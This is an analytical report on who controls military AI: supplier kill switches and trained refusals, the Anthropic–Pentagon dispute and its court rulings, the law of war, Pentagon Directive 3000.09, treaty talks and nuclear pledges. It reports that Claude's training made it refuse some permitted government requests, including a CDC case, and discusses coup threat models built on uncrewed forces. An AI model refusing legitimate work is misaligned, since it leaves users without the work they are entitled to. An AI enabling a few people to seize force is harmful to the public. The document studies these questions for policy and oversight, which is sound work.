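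The campaign against Iran is weak evidence for a coming coup because it still depended on people to approve targets, maintain aircraft and crew ships. A force that needs so many people cannot easily turn on its own government without their help. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change this if it built a large uncrewed force that a few people could direct.

Observers could test both views. Kulveit and colleagues' view would be stronger if organisations that kept human review were outcompeted by those that dropped it, and if governments became less responsive as their revenue shifted from wages to AI profits. It would be weaker if organisations that had delegated too much took decisions back after serious failures and stayed competitive. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be stronger if AI became far more capable while institutions continued to limit what it could decide. It would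 be hard to defend if armies and companies began handing critical decisions to AI within months of each new advance.

Davidson and colleagues see the figure to watch as the smallest number of people who could direct enough force to take a capital, compared with the number who could stop them. Governments do not publish these numbers, but legislators could ask for them before funding an uncrewed force. They could also require any order to use such a force at home to pass through several people who answer to different institutions and can each block it.

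## What AI suppliers can refuse or switch off

The company that supplies the software for an uncrewed force may also be able to block an order, either by switching the software off or by having trained it to refuse certain tasks. Whether the company can do either depends mostly on where the software runs.

### Three ways to supply a model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A supplier can keep the weights on its own servers and answer customers' requests over a network. It can install a copy on a customer's isolated network, as some companies do for classified military work. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

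| | Supplier's own servers | Copy on the customer's isolated network | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access | Supplier, at any moment | Customer; the supplier can only withhold later versions | Nobody, once people have copies |
| Who can change the model | Supplier, at any moment | Supplier until delivery, then only by providing a new version that the customer installs | Anyone with a copy |
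| Who can see how people use it | Supplier, unless the contract or design prevents it | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who controls trained refusals | Supplier | Supplier until delivery; the customer can test for them | Supplier at first, but users can train them away |

A supplier has the most power when it runs the model itself. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three protections in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Of the two technical protections, only the training is part of the weights and stays with them when they are moved elsewhere.

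A supplier that can switch off its services may not know when to do so. In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it did not look at customers' data, so it reviewed its own business records, and in September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. By then, the *Guardian* reported, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere.

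On an isolated network, the customer controls whether the software runs but still depends on the supplier for new versions. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven, and its defence minister said that the servers, the data and "all the keys" would stay in Polish hands. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, replies that this does not settle who updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave after three years. If Poland does run everything itself, Palantir could not stop a Polish strike by cutting a connection to its own servers. But it could decline to renew the contract, and Polish staff who had forgotten how to work without Maven would then struggle.

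A supplier that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all control over how the model is used. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but that did not stop Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the army, from building a military intelligence tool on a Llama model, which they described in 2024.

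### Starlink near Crimea in 2022

The best-known case of a company being able to cut off a service used in a war involves satellites rather than AI. In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Their operators steered them through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The drones lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore without exploding.

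Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published a year later, said Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had turned nothing off, because Starlink had never been active there. He said that Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, and that he had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed that coverage already reached Crimea.

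The correction matters for judging Musk, since refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack. It matters less for judging who had the last say, because on either account Ukraine's commanders had decided to attack and a company's owner was able to prevent it. The commanders also did not know where their control over the drones would end.

In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered an actual Starlink shutdown elsewhere during the same period, over parts of southern Ukraine where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine in 2023. A contract gives a government a right to the service, but SpaceX still operates the satellites.

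### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. It had been using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security customers, since March. According to the district court, Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations by January 2026, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first, and its security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while they were in force.

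That autumn, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

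The distrust then grew over a military operation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, while talking to another military software supplier. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

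On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to supply the military. The court later observed that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

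The formal designations, under two laws, are dated 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations and written the risk assessment, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

### A model without a kill switch

Michael's assessment warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. If so, Anthropic would have had much the same power as SpaceX. Anthropic answered in April that it had no "kill switch" for models in classified systems and could not see how the military used them, as Axios' *Anthropic* reports. In May, government lawyers were still arguing that the company might shut Claude off at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

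The evidence on this point strongly favours Anthropic. By August, the government had backed away from the claim in the California case and had offered nothing there to rebut Anthropic's description of its systems. Anthropic hands over a finished model that does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it afterwards. Changing the model's behaviour requires training a new one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. A monitor in Claude Gov scores requests for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

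But Anthropic could still influence the model's behavior before delivering it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. These refusals resulted from the model's training, so nobody at Anthropic had to decide to refuse a particular request. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

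The two courts seem to contradict each other about this power. In California, Judge Rita Lin called the military usage policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both statements can be true because Lin was describing a model the Pentagon already had, while Katsas was describing how Anthropic could train the next one.

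The Pentagon's testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but does not remove it. Suppose a model refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers who try 500 such requests have a 61 percent chance of seeing no refusal, and even after 3,000 they have a 5 percent chance. Refusals that the supplier has announced are much easier to find, since testers can request the prohibited task itself. It is harder to find cases where a model misclassifies a permitted task as prohibited, which can happen with any supplier's model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

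How much a refusal matters also depends on what the model is doing. An analyst can read a report that Claude refuses to summarise, but if a model that controls an interceptor refuses to fire, the missile gets through. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would keep Claude out of systems like the interceptor, where a sudden refusal would do the most harm.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. This would be serious if accurate, because a president with six minutes to decide on a nuclear response could not spend two of them finding a company's chief executive. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Phoning a company for an exception is a poor procedure for an emergency, but without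 an exception the restriction would have applied.

### Two laws, two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation violated the law the government had used to justify it. That law concerns sabotage, and Lin saw no basis for suspecting that a company that openly refused a contract term would secretly sabotage its software. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could have used ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic never disputed.

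On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the difference largely to the wording of the two laws.

| | Law in the California case (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law in the Washington case (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
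|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to Katsas and Rao |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority concluded that Anthropic manipulates Claude, within the meaning of this law, by training it to refuse certain tasks. It reasoned that the training is deliberate and shapes the model's design, that the refusals limit what Claude does for the customer, and that "manipulate" in ordinary English can mean simply to arrange or control something, without ill will. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With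 Anthropic* (2026), but held that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why.

The majority also found that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority thought this and the dispute over the overseas operation made it reasonable to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The court accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing each system that used it.

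Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor that openly enforces a lawful restriction must give in to the defense secretary or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

The majority's reading fits the phrase "any person" well, but it has no obvious limit. Developers train refusals into nearly every commercial model, so the government could apply the same reasoning to any of them. *National Law Review* adds that the reasoning could cover a software company that cuts off customers who do not pay. The law also requires that an exclusion be necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. These limits are weak if courts accept the secretary's judgement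 on both, as the majority largely did here.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, and the angry posts of 27 February support that view. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, a finding supported by the months of negotiation before those posts. It also noted that Anthropic had spoken out about AI safety for years without retaliation.

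Neither ruling has ended the dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that Lin's injunction was permanent, but the designation upheld in Washington still keeps Claude out of military contracts. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

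### Whether a supplier should have a say

The best argument for the government starts from the fact that voters can remove a president who uses the military badly, but not the chief executive of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Commanders also have to know before a battle what their equipment will do. If each of ten suppliers had its own list of forbidden uses, a system that used products from all ten could do only what every list allowed, and no elected official would have chosen that combination of limits. Katsas took seriously both the danger that a constrained model might shut down during an operation and the danger that an unconstrained one might invent targets. He concluded that the president and the defense secretary must weigh these dangers against each other.

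Anthropic's best argument is that the supplier knows things about the product that the buyer does not. Amodei told the Pentagon that the restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail, not from doubts about the military's expertise. In an interview reported by Deseret News, he said Anthropic did not categorically oppose fully autonomous weapons and had offered to help develop prototypes in a test environment. A supplier that can decline a use can act on test results, whereas Patriot's testers could not change how the Army used the system.

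This argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was to what a reliable system could do within existing law. Although many people share that concern, it is a judgement about policy, on which a company has no special expertise. Anthropic's case then has to rest on the freedom that people and businesses ordinarily have to decline work they consider wrong.

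The two arguments conflict less than the public dispute suggests. If a supplier declines a use before delivery, the government can buy from someone else, but it could not replace a service in time if the supplier cut it off during an operation. The complaint about a veto therefore fits Starlink much better than Claude in a classified network. It would also apply to Claude if no other company could supply a comparable model, because a refusal in advance would then determine what the military could do.

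The military found replacements for Claude but needed time to install them. The Pentagon used Claude in the war against Iran even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. In September, about seven months after the break, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration as nearly complete. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This conflicts with Lin's order, which says that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations and held out only on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

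This speed weakens one of the safeguards against an AI-enabled coup. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But it can change suppliers, and a leader could use those seven months to look for one that would scrutinize requests less. The dispute did at least alert the public, the courts and other companies to what the Pentagon wanted.

### The terms other companies accepted

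OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's collapsed. It said it had the same two restrictions as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI repeated these limits in a statement of principles in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The wording of the contract explains how OpenAI could agree when Anthropic did not. The passages OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", but forbid using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's restriction would have applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's depends on rules such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite.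 In a leaked message to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

That judgement may be too harsh, because OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI accepted less formal say than Anthropic wanted but kept more practical control. It might notice and block a prohibited use, while Anthropic could do neither once Claude was in a classified network. By the Pentagon's reasoning, this ought to make OpenAI the greater risk, which suggests that the Pentagon cared more about the contract term than about the technical power to interfere.

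Other companies asked for less. Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work in February, according to news reports. According to press accounts, an agreement Google signed in April permits any lawful government purpose. It states that Google's AI is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The statement about intended use may influence careful officials, but Google could not enforce it against others.

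A company that holds out for stricter terms therefore risks losing the work to one that does not. A bank that keeps its human reviewers faces the same risk when its rival relies on software. A law would bind all the suppliers and the government. Amodei has said the long-term answer should come from Congress, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

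## What law and international agreements require

Governments that use AI in war must already obey laws, most of which are older than the technology. Some concern the judgement behind each attack, and others the design of a weapon years before anyone fires it. Outsiders can check compliance with only some of them.

### The law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties this law imposes, and the table shows what each would mean for the launcher on the country road.

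| Duty | What it demands | Question about the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objects | Is the vehicle a launcher or a hay lorry? |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | How many villagers might the strike kill, and how much does this launcher matter? |
| Precautions | Take every feasible step to verify the target and spare civilians | Is there time for a second pass, or would a smaller bomb do? |

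The fullest treaty text is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties. Under the protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target. The attacking side must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The duties therefore apply from the first planning until the last moment anyone can stop the weapon.

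Article 36 of the protocol also requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but they do not have to publish their findings.

An army's own lawyers and courts do most of the checking. Outsiders usually get involved afterwards and have little power. The UN-backed mission that examined the strike on the school at Minab could publish its finding but not punish anyone. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but ordinarily only if the accused is a citizen of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

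### Whether these duties already require human control

The protocol does not contain the words "human control". Some people think it requires such control anyway, because its duties fall on people. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot weigh the harm to civilians, and nobody can call off an attack by a weapon they cannot contact. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has warned that autonomous weapons make it hard to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

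Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes the US position at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that March. US delegates held that the law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but not a fixed standard of control. They refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In their view, the right amount of judgement varies. A system that shoots down drones over a threatened base may need less human input at the time of use than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target.

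Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack, which treaty law does not settle. A commander might confine a drone to one valley between 2 and 4 a.m. and weigh the danger to civilians at 1:30. If the whole mission is a single attack, that judgement may be enough. If each shot is an attack, someone arguably has to judge again at 3:40, when a family has stopped for the night beside a targeted launcher.

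The two wordings would also lead an investigator to ask different questions, because "good faith" concerns what the commander honestly believed and "control" concerns whether anyone could have changed the outcome. The American phrase also includes "care", which a commander may fail to show by sending an unstoppable weapon towards a village. But an officer who honestly approves a bad recommendation after a few seconds could more easily meet the American standard than a standard of control.

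The Lieber Institute article is fairly sympathetic to American flexibility, but it warns that in a long war with many targets, the standard may become more of a formality than a real constraint. Its example comes from the disputed reports about Lavender. It proposes minimum review procedures, software that is easier to understand, and stricter control for high-risk functions.

### Directive 3000.09

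The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive sets conditions for building and using these weapons. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision while at the Pentagon, said it prohibits no particular weapon system.

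The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, but many systems do not need one. The table follows the categories in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2023 version kept its outline.

| System | Who picks the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator picks a target or a "specific target group" | Not required |
| Supervised defence of a base or ship against sudden or massed attack | The machine, which may not select people, while an operator supervises | Not required |
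| Non-lethal electronic attack on equipment | The machine | Not required |
| Other autonomous weapons | The machine | Required before development and again before fielding |
| Software that recommends targets, such as Maven | Staff, with the software's help | Outside the directive |

Three senior officials must approve a weapon at each of the two stages. They consider, among other things, whether it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, whether it will stop or ask an operator. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but under the 2012 text cannot waive the separate legal review.

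The officials therefore assess whether a design leaves room for human judgement, not whether an officer exercised it in a particular case. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for defending bases, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

Some cases are hard to classify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose. If they are, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review; otherwise, it needs that review.

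In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop, since it sets out how a fully autonomous weapon can be approved. The official may still be right about current practice. Tan knows of no report that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also knows of no direct Pentagon statement that it has not.

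The last row of the table shows the larger gap. The directive covers weapons, so it did not govern how staff used Maven to prepare the strikes on Iran. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, proposes to close that gap by applying a standard of meaningful human control from the development of a target to the attack on it. DiNapoli also wants the Pentagon to stop using "the loop" as a standard, because people can draw it wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but only on the loop if it is defined as keeping a distance from the car ahead. Likewise, an official could promise a human in the loop of a campaign even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

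### Who can check the Pentagon

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress can learn more, because the law requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees a yearly report, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to tell Congress when it waives a review.

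Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how the Pentagon follows a different set of guidelines, its six tenets for responsible AI from 2021. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in service. The Pentagon division that helps staff understand the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people and had hired three.

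Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The tenets are also only a memo, which has less force than a directive. Even so, a review can hardly protect a commander's say over a system if the people building it do not know whether anyone will monitor its behavior.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the purpose is to adopt AI deliberately while respecting the chain of command.

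As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 text still applies, since the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version. One could still exist, because the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of a change within 30 days but does not have to tell the public.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the short deadline. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might cause such accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

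The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which is close to an effective say. But it doesn't specify who must have this ability or how quickly they must be able to use it. The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers, requiring that no company be able to disable or degrade a system that the military depends on. Nobody can enforce any of it in court, because the president expressly ruled out creating such a right.

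Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September Hegseth told the armed services to finish the legal review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough time for a net gun or a familiar jammer. But the order also requires an official who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system to sign an explanation and send it to a task force. If approving takes less paperwork, officials have a reason to approve doubtful cases.

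### The Senate's text

The president or the defense secretary can change a directive without going through Congress, but not a statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's standard and its review process into a draft of the 2027 defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The military would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and keep a register of failures and near misses.

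The draft would also apply to more than weapons. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would presumably cover Maven. But the committee did not specify what that judgement must involve, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on a target could still claim to have exercised it. The records might be more useful than the standard, because an investigator could see from them what the officer knew. The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

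The draft would ban the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, NOTUS reports, and would ban anyone from using it for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. A president who ordered retaliation based on a machine's mistaken warning would not break the proposed law, because the president would have made the decision.

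None of this is law yet. A motion to begin debate in the Senate failed on 14 July over the bill's cost and the conflict with Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and that version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong rules, and Congress had not finished the bill at the start of December.

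### The treaty talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. In December 2021 most members wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

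Governments then had a group of experts draft possible wording. In March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding requirement for "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over a weapon from design to use. By September, the group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. Consensus required wording that the United States, which had rejected "human control" in March, could accept.

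The members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with this draft. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

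The decision, reached on 21 November, gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement that leaves a treaty possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. For now, the decision requires governments to keep talking but places no new duty on anyone who uses a weapon.

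Supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and fears that criminals and armed groups will acquire such weapons. American delegates argue that existing law is sufficient, that commanders remain accountable, and that a fixed standard would constrain armies whose enemies follow no such standard. Russia has also long said that existing law is enough.

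A treaty requiring people to stay in charge of drones would also restrict the enemies that joined it, which weakens the objection that such a rule would put a country at a disadvantage against them. The objection is stronger if enemies could join and then cheat, because a country that followed the rule would face a faster opponent and might never be able to prove the violation.

Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but it would not bind states that stayed out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and several countries near Russia have recently left it. A separate treaty might still discourage other armies from buying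 such weapons and suppliers from making them.

### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear launch. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty, define human control or arrange inspections.

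President Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. If Bessent is right, the new understanding is far broader than the 2024 one but less well documented.

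It would also need to define "involved," which could describe an officer who approves each strike or a general who switched on a swarm the week before.

A 2024 White House framework, as DiNapoli quotes it, prohibited using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule to the warning as well as the launch. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the memorandum to which the framework belonged, along with "associated guidance", so the rule has probably lapsed. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy contained the same commitment, and American officials still describe a human in the loop as US policy. But any administration can revise a policy, and the nuclear ban in the Senate's text would not replace the part about informing.

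### Proving that a person decided

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, but satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program gives the launch order. Conflicting accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system show how hard this is to establish, even for people close to the system.

Battlefield drones are even harder to verify. A software update that nobody outside the unit would notice can allow a drone that used to wait for approval to attack by itself. An inspector who examined the drone before the update would have accurate findings, but they wouldn't show whether it still waits for approval.

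Physical barriers are easier to demonstrate. One country could let another watch an exercise in which a missile does not respond until two officers turn their keys. This might reassure a rival that people are part of the launch process, but it would not show that the officers could recognise a false warning. Few governments would want to reveal how their launch procedures work.

Records are another kind of evidence, but they can expose a nominal review more easily than they can confirm a real one. If a tamper-proof log shows that one officer approved 180 targets in an hour, the officer had an average of 20 seconds for each, which is good evidence that the checks were shallow. A log of three approvals in an hour proves much less, because the officer may have spent the time on something else or had only the machine's summary to read. Rival governments would face a further problem, because each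 would supply its own log.

Domestic investigators can do better than foreign inspectors because they can question the officers and compare the log with messages and images. This is a reason to value the record-keeping in the Senate's text even if foreign inspectors never see the records.

A pledge that nobody can verify may still be worth having if each side would want to keep it anyway. Countries largely do want to keep human approval for nuclear launches, because a country that starts a nuclear war by mistake is likely to be destroyed in it. They have much less reason to keep it for drones, since the side that secretly drops it may win the battle.

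### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Civilian law can be more demanding about the people who supervise a machine. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing whether someone should get a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop it from running. An organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

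The law requires more than one overseer for one use of AI, the remote identification of people from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second crew member made no difference in Skitka's experiments, but the law at least requires the two people to verify the match separately.

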